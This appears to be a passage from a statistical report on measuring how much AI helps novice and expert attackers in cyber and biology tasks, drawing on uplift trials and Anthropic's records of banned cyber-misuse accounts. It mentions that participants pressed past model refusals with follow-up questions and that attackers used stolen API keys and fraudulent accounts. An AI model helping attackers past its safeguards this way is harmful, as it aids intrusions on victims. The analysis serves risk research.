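|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of novices' results with AI | 38% finish, 62% do not | Differences between people, and luck | Stays about the same |
| 95% confidence interval for novices' average gain | −2 to 38 points | Uncertainty | Narrows to 12 to 24 points |
| Difference between the two tiers' average gains | 13 points, with an interval from −17 to 43 | Variability between groups, measured with uncertainty | Interval narrows to 4 to 22 points |

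The interval from −2 to 38 points is an estimate of the average benefit among novices, though a modeller might misread it as the range of individual benefits, with some novices gaining nothing and others gaining 38 points. The interval could be this wide even if every novice benefited equally, and a large enough trial would make it very narrow even if novices differed enormously.

The interval for the difference between the tiers is the widest because it combines the errors in both tiers' gains. At these rates, a trial with about 190 novices would have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain. Detecting a 13-point difference between the tiers would take about 1,650 participants. A trial of 157 people is therefore too small to show that novices benefit more, and its non-significant result is not evidence that the tiers benefit equally. A modeller could use 13 points as the best estimate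 of the difference, but would need a wide range around it.

### Why a trial does not show who benefits

Each participant in a trial with two groups works either with AI or without it. Nobody can observe how the same person would have done in the other group. Randomisation makes the groups similar on average, so the difference between their completion rates estimates the average effect, but many different patterns of individual effects could produce the same average. Here are two extreme patterns for 100 novices, using the invented rates:

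| Novices who would | If AI hinders nobody | If AI hinders as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Finish with or without AI | 20 | 0 |
| Finish only with AI | 18 | 38 |
| Finish only without AI | 0 | 20 |
| Fail either way | 62 | 42 |
| **Completion without AI** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **Completion with AI** | **38%** | **38%** |

The share of novices who finish only because of AI could be anywhere from 18% to 38%. The last column is far-fetched, but AI can hinder some people. In RAND's trial, the model refused a question from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups, which slowed them down.

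Data from a single attempt per person also can't separate skill from luck. A 38% completion rate could mean that 38 in 100 novices always succeed with AI and the rest never do, or that every novice has a 38% chance each time. If attackers make three independent attempts each, 38% of them succeed at least once in the first case and 76% in the second. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, but a modeller who wants to know how many different people will succeed needs data on several attempts by each person.

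Some researchers measure each person twice. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405b model. This allows a before-and-after comparison for each person, but because everyone used AI second, practice, tiredness or an easier challenge could look like an effect of AI.

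### Which group gains more

On RAND's easiest chain, novices gained more percentage points than technical participants, and their completion rate almost certainly rose by a larger ratio too. Technical participants would have the larger ratio only if their completion rate without AI was less than 28% (5/18) of the novices' rate, which is implausible for a more skilled group. At the invented rates, the ratios are 1.9 for novices and 1.1 for technical participants.

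On a harder attack, novices could still gain more as a ratio while technical participants gain more in percentage points, like the beginner and the professional in the first section's example. Too few people completed RAND's harder chains to tell whether this happens.

Two biology studies of novices show how far the measures can diverge in real data. One was done in a laboratory, and its figures are for growing cells. The other, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), was done on computers.

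| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells in a laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Answering questions and coding on a computer | about 5% | about 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 4.2 |

AI added slightly more percentage points in the laboratory, but the ratio was much larger on the computer tasks. The computer study describes novices as "4.16×" more accurate with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, so multiplying a success probability by 4.16 would overstate the uplift.

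RAND's speed ratios can also mislead because they compare only people who finished. Suppose two in ten novices would finish without AI, in 4 hours each. With AI, the same two would take 2 hours each, and two weaker novices would also finish, in 6 hours each. The average is 4 hours in both cases, so the speed ratio is 1 even though AI helped all four. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because AI changes who finishes and therefore who is compared.

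### Hong and colleagues' biology trial

The laboratory figures come from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that used harmless materials and were modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

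The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared to five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The same counts give a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to 7.

Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had earlier imagined a three-month trial in which 10 more in every 100 STEM graduates completed the laboratory work with AI than without it. A gain that large is outside the interval. But the comparison is loose because most of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, they had only eight weeks, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

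Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The specialists and superforecasters they surveyed predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. All these figures were far too high, as was the predicted benefit from AI. Modellers who rely on experts for success probabilities should therefore allow for large errors, including errors that many experts share.

The planning calculation also shows the effect of correlated skills. Hong and colleagues assumed that 53%, 58.5% and 42% of people without AI would complete the three core tasks. If success at each task were independent, 13% would complete all three. The planned figure was 18.8% because they assumed that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another, with a correlation of 0.40.

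Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results from all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval reflects uncertainty about the average effect on such a task. The statistical model allows for differences in skill but assumes that AI has the same effect on everyone's odds on a given task, so it can't show whether some people benefit more.

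In a separate analysis of the cell-growing task, the effect of AI did not vary significantly with reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI. This is weak evidence that everyone benefits equally, because the trial was small. It also admitted only people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it could not have revealed a difference between novices and experts.

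Some participants hardly used AI, while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Heavier users were not significantly more successful. The trial measures the average effect of being *offered* AI, however much participants used it, and attackers might use it more or less than the volunteers did.

How well people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed one of the core tasks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. Of the 77 people with AI, only 29 used the right ingredients and method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. This suggests that up to 41% of those with the right plan succeeded at the hands-on work. Mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Newer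 models may therefore help novices more and reduce the advantage of people who write good prompts.

### Script Kiddie Uplift

A "script kiddie" is an unskilled hacker who relies on other people's code. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested ten AI models on eight tasks that such a person might attempt, and most of the models produced working code. This part of the study had no human participants, so it measures what AI models can do and not how much results vary between people.

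They also ran a study with 38 novices and 101 attempts at the tasks. Novices who received AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Hong and colleagues likewise found that people with AI got further through most tasks but did not complete the core sequence more often. Counting steps makes a trial more sensitive, but an attack that stops halfway may do no harm, so a modeller can't convert an extra step directly into a higher success probability.

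They also estimate a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen novice with the code does better than a randomly chosen novice without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure could be 59% even if AI helped everyone, so it isn't the share of people who benefited. If scores follow a bell curve and AI raises everybody's score by about a third of a standard deviation, the chance is still only 59%, because many people without AI were more able to begin with.

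Che and colleagues also report that weaker performers benefited more. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, which weakens it as direct evidence that uplift differs between people. If half of the variation in scores is due to luck, people who score two points below average in one session will on average score only one point below in the next, even if AI has no effect. Ranking people on one set of tasks and measuring their gains on others would avoid the problem.

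### Studies that include experts

Few trials include the most skilled people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists a 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift from Claude 3. The 57 participants in the computer-based biology study and the 153 in Hong and colleagues' trial were all novices.

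*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies, on subjects from biology to software engineering. The median study had 110 participants, and researchers mostly recruited people who were easy to reach, for example through partner organisations or social media. If 110 people were divided evenly by tier and access to AI, the margin of error on the difference between the tiers' gains would be about 35 percentage points at the rates invented for RAND's trial.

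The NeuroGrid hacking contest provides much more data on skilled people, but it did not randomly assign teams to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams of AI agents with human oversight attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared to 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. The teams that used AI may already have been more skilled or committed, so the gap is not a reliable estimate of what AI added.

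Among the top-ranked teams, Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* reports that the gap in solved challenges narrowed, but the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast on each challenge. Hack The Box hosted the contest and uses the results to advise companies on hiring. If the speed gain is real, a model that includes only success probabilities would omit much of AI's benefit to experts. In the misuse equation, faster work could mean more attempts a year. RAND's smaller speed ratio for technical participants does not settle whether the gain is real, because the ratio was not statistically significant and the participants used chatbots and were less skilled than the best contest teams.

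### From volunteers to attackers

A risk model needs an estimate of how much AI would help actual attackers, but RAND's trial tested volunteers. Volunteers may be less determined than attackers, and they face no risk of arrest. They also had only eight hours for the harder challenges, while a real attacker might continue for months. These differences could make the measured uplift too high or too low, so a safety margin in one direction would not reliably correct for them.

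The task in the trial may also be much easier than the attack in the model. Suppose novices have a 1% chance of success in the attack without AI, and the modeller wants to apply the invented rise from 20% to 38% on RAND's easiest chain. The answer depends on the scale:

| What the modeller assumes is the same for both tasks | Success probability with AI |
|---|---|
| The difference, 18 percentage points | 19% |
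| The ratio, 1.9 | 1.9% |
| The odds ratio, 2.45 | 2.4% |

All three methods reproduce the trial's results exactly, but their predictions differ tenfold. Finding out which is right would require a trial on a task closer to the real attack, or several trials of increasing difficulty, rather than more participants on the easy chain.

RAND's participants sometimes had to deal with refusals, so the trial measured AI with some safeguards in place. Adding the safety case's evasion time to that result would count part of the safeguards' effect twice. Hong and colleagues' models ran without safety classifiers, so their result is a closer match for an unprotected assistant.

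Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful uplift as the increase beyond what conventional tools already allow, so the comparison group should have tools such as search engines but not AI. Keeping AI out of that group becomes harder as AI becomes part of everyday software. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group reported using AI occasionally, even though it was blocked on study computers.

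The models in RAND's trial are also out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran the same challenges with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, a tool that lets AI carry out tasks by itself. The AI solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and minimal supervision. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had also completed AISI's hardest cybersecurity test, a simulation of a research company's network, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

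If agents let everyone complete RAND's easiest chain, then at the invented rates novices would gain 80 points and technical participants 50, instead of 18 and 5. The two tiers would then be equally likely to succeed at that task, but attackers would still differ in intent, resources and the targets they choose. Sperisen and colleagues did not test whether novices could use the agents as well as the researchers did, though they expect that such tools, which are still somewhat difficult to install, will quickly become easier to install.

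The challenges also had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include them. Experts may keep more of their advantage over novices when they have to react to a defender, and AI may also strengthen the defence. Equal results on undefended systems would therefore not justify giving novices and experts the same success probability in a real attack.

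## Anthropic's records of accounts banned for cyber misuse

Trials such as RAND's measure what volunteers can do with AI. AI companies also learn something about real attackers by investigating customers who misuse their systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

Of the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking, Guru and colleagues studied only those with enough detail about the user's activities to match those activities to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. They gave each account a risk score. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

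### How Anthropic scored the accounts

The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three components:

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | The user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How much the AI model could help with the requested harm, and how far the interface allows automation |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

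Guru and colleagues add the components instead of multiplying them, so that an account still stands out if one component is zero or unknown. One of their examples is a beginner who intends no harm but accidentally produces a working hacking tool with AI. The misuse equation would give this person an expected harm of zero, because they make no attempts to attack. An account with components of 30, 30 and 0 scores 60, the same as an account with 20, 20 and 20. Multiplying the components would give 0 and 8,000. Guru and colleagues say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts rated medium or higher grew by a factor of 1.7, but expected harm could have grown by much more or much less.

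The score also reflects both the attacker and the AI. The same person making the same kind of request could score higher in 2026 than in 2025 because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had become more capable. A modeller therefore can't use the risk ratings as skill groups like RAND's novices and technical participants.

A moderate rise in scores can move many accounts past a cut-off. If the scores followed a bell curve of constant width, raising the average by 0.58 standard deviations would increase the share of accounts past the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a rise of less than 6 points on the 100-point scale.

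### An observed spread of attackers

Anthropic's records concern people who tried to misuse AI, whereas expert estimates of how attackers differ are partly guesswork. The accounts' scores averaged 46.8 and reached 100 for the group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move between computers inside a network they had broken into, and their scores averaged 56.4.

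Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other components of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation in them (0.28² ≈ 0.08). According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This suggests that a modeller who divides attackers into novices and experts will still find large differences within each group.

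The true correlation may be stronger. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and their use of tools, and errors in those grades would tend to weaken any correlation. The way Anthropic finds accounts could weaken it too. For example, if skill had nothing to do with harm, 400 attackers might include 100 who are skilled and harmful, 100 skilled and harmless, 100 unskilled and harmful, and 100 unskilled and harmless. If investigators noticed everyone who was skilled or harmful, they would miss only the last group. Half of the skilled attackers in their records would then be harmful, compared with all of the unskilled ones, so skill would appear to make attackers *less* harmful.

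### Attackers missing from the records

Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company's investigators find suspicious activity: detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public information. Attackers who escape all four are missing from the records. So are people who use another company's AI or none at all, and people who have considered an attack but never tried one. Users who asked a few questions and gave up are probably underrepresented, because they left little detail to analyse.

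If skilled attackers are better at hiding, the records will understate their share. For example, if a population has 900 novices and 100 experts, and a company catches 20% of the novices but only 2% of the experts, its records will contain 180 novices and 2 experts. Experts will make up about 1% of the records but 10% of the population. Collecting more records in the same way would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

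Tips from outside partners offer a partial check on how many attackers Anthropic's own tools catch. If partners report 50 attackers and the tools had already flagged 30 of them, the tools catch roughly 60% of attackers like these. A modeller could use such rates to correct the mix of attackers in the ban records, at least for the kinds that partners tend to notice.

An account also doesn't always correspond to one attacker. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation that used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training a rival AI model. This wasn't hacking, but a hacker can also open several accounts. Some attackers use someone else's account. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys,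 the codes that give a customer's software access to Claude. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled during 2026.

One attacker may also use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A single company's records can then understate how capable an attacker is or how much they depend on AI.

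### Why the share of higher-risk accounts might have risen

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Guru and colleagues do not give the number of accounts in each half of the year, but if there were 416 in each, the 95% interval for the 22.6-percentage-point increase would run from 16 to 29 points. This interval accounts for chance in which accounts ended up in the data, but not for changes in how Anthropic found them.

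Several changes could have produced the same rise. In this invented example, a company initially records 10% of all attackers. "Higher risk" means a rating of medium or above.

| Situation | Higher-risk attackers | Lower-risk attackers | Higher-risk records | Lower-risk records | Higher-risk share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Second half, if more capable attackers arrive | 2,500 | 2,000 | 250 | 200 | 56% |
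| Second half, if existing attackers do more with AI | 1,680 | 1,320 | 168 | 132 | 56% |
| Second half, if the company catches 25% of higher-risk attackers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 200 | 56% |
| Second half, if lower-risk attackers switch to other AI | 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 80 | 56% |

The number of higher-risk attackers grows by 1,500 if capable people arrive, by 680 if existing attackers do more, and not at all in the other two cases. If Anthropic published the number of accounts in each half, that would help narrow down the explanations. But an influx of capable attackers and better detection would produce the same records here, so a modeller would also need evidence about detection. If the company still had a sample of older activity, it could run its newest detection tools on it to see how many attackers it had missed.

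Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Across violations of every kind, Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Its January 2026 update reported 1.45 million for the second half, and its July 2026 update reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. More customers, more rule-breaking and stricter enforcement could all have contributed to this sixteenfold increase in a year. The totals don't measure how well Anthropic detects hackers, but they make it risky to assume that its detection stayed the same.

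Some evidence suggests that attackers were also doing more with AI. In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues saw an 8.9% increase in the use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network, and an 8.6% decrease in its use for phishing. They also saw more users with low or medium skill relying on AI during live break-ins, not only to prepare for them. They conclude that the population is moving towards riskier activities without attackers having to become more skilled. Better detection of live break-ins could produce some of this pattern.

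OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise found that the attackers it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes a Russian-speaking attacker who had a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial platforms before using the same methods against AI companies. Such cases fit the explanation that established attackers are doing more, but they are weak evidence of how common this is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

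Guru and colleagues also write that the *number* of attackers using AI is growing, but their figures are shares, which can rise even when the number falls, as in the last row of the table. Later reports from Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to include a comparable count. Anthropic's September report presents case studies, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, covers two propaganda campaigns.

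Google uses a wider range of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines information from Gemini, Google's AI model, with investigations of break-ins at victims' organisations. The November 2026 edition also covers the misuse of other companies' tools. Investigations that begin with a victim can find attackers who never used Google's AI, but they will still miss attackers who failed without anyone noticing, many of whom may be novices.

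### When AI brings in new attackers

These records don't show directly whether AI has created new attackers. Someone who first appears in Anthropic's data in 2026 might be a beginner or a criminal with ten years' experience who has just started using Claude. A risk model still has to account for newcomers, because they can change both the number of attackers and their average probability of success.

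As an invented example, suppose that without AI, 100 attackers each make one attempt a year and succeed 30% of the time. With AI, they succeed 33% of the time, and 900 newcomers each make one attempt a year and succeed 2% of the time.

| Attackers | Number | Success probability | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers without AI | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Existing attackers with AI | 100 | 33% | 33 |
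| Newcomers with AI | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Everyone with AI | 1,000 | 5.1% | 51 |

Expected successes rise from 30 to 51, an uplift of 1.7 as a ratio or 21 as a difference. Although AI makes no attacker worse, the average success probability falls from 30% to 5.1% because nine in ten attackers are now newcomers who rarely succeed.

A modeller can get the wrong number of successes by, for example, taking the number of attackers from an AI company's records, which include the newcomers, and the success probability from experts who are thinking of established attackers. Multiplying 1,000 attackers by 33% gives 330 successes, more than six times the correct figure. The opposite mismatch, 100 attackers at the new average of 5.1%, gives about 5 successes, and AI would seem to have prevented most attacks.

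The number of attackers and their success probability must describe the same people. The safest method is to calculate the existing attackers' successes and the newcomers' successes separately and add them, as in the table. A model that adjusts the two numbers independently misses the connection between them.

Another way to keep the numbers consistent is to count everyone who might attack, whether or not they currently do. The population is then 1,000 people both with and without AI, and the 900 go from zero attempts a year each without AI to one with it. Righetti's bioterrorism model works like this.

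Multiplying averages would still give the wrong answer, because more skilled people are also more likely to try, as in Righetti's model. Suppose the 900 would have succeeded 0.5% of the time if they had tried without AI. Multiplying averages would then put the baseline at 3.45 successes instead of 30, making the uplift appear almost 15-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

In the table, newcomers account for 18 of the 21 additional successes. Their success probability is therefore the most important number to estimate accurately, and past attacks provide no direct evidence about it. The total with AI would be 42 if that probability were 1% instead of 2%, and 69 if it were 4%. Even at 0.33%, newcomers would add as many successes as existing attackers gain from AI.

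Total harm also depends on how much damage newcomers do. If a newcomer's successful attack caused a tenth as much damage as an established attacker's, the 70% rise in successful attacks would increase total harm by only 16%.

A change in the mix of attackers is therefore a poor measure of the change in harm. In this example, the share of skilled attackers falls from 100% to 10% while successes increase. In Anthropic's data, the share of higher-risk accounts rose, but harm could still have fallen if enough attackers had given up or moved elsewhere. To estimate the change in harm, a modeller needs the number of attackers of each kind and how often they succeed.

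This is a problem for a model that takes its distribution of skill from past attacks, because those attacks came from people who were willing to try without AI, and AI can change who is willing. A nested simulation can allow for this by using the same existing attackers with and without AI, and adding newcomers only to the case with AI. The outer loop would draw the uncertain number of newcomers and their average success probability.

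If there could be anywhere from 0 to 1,800 newcomers, each with a 2% chance of success, expected successes with AI would range from 33 to 69, and the uplift ratio from 1.1 to 2.3. A simulation that included only the original 100 attackers would give 33 expected successes and a ratio of 1.1 on every pass. Better data about those attackers would make that estimate more precise, but the simulation would still leave out the newcomers.
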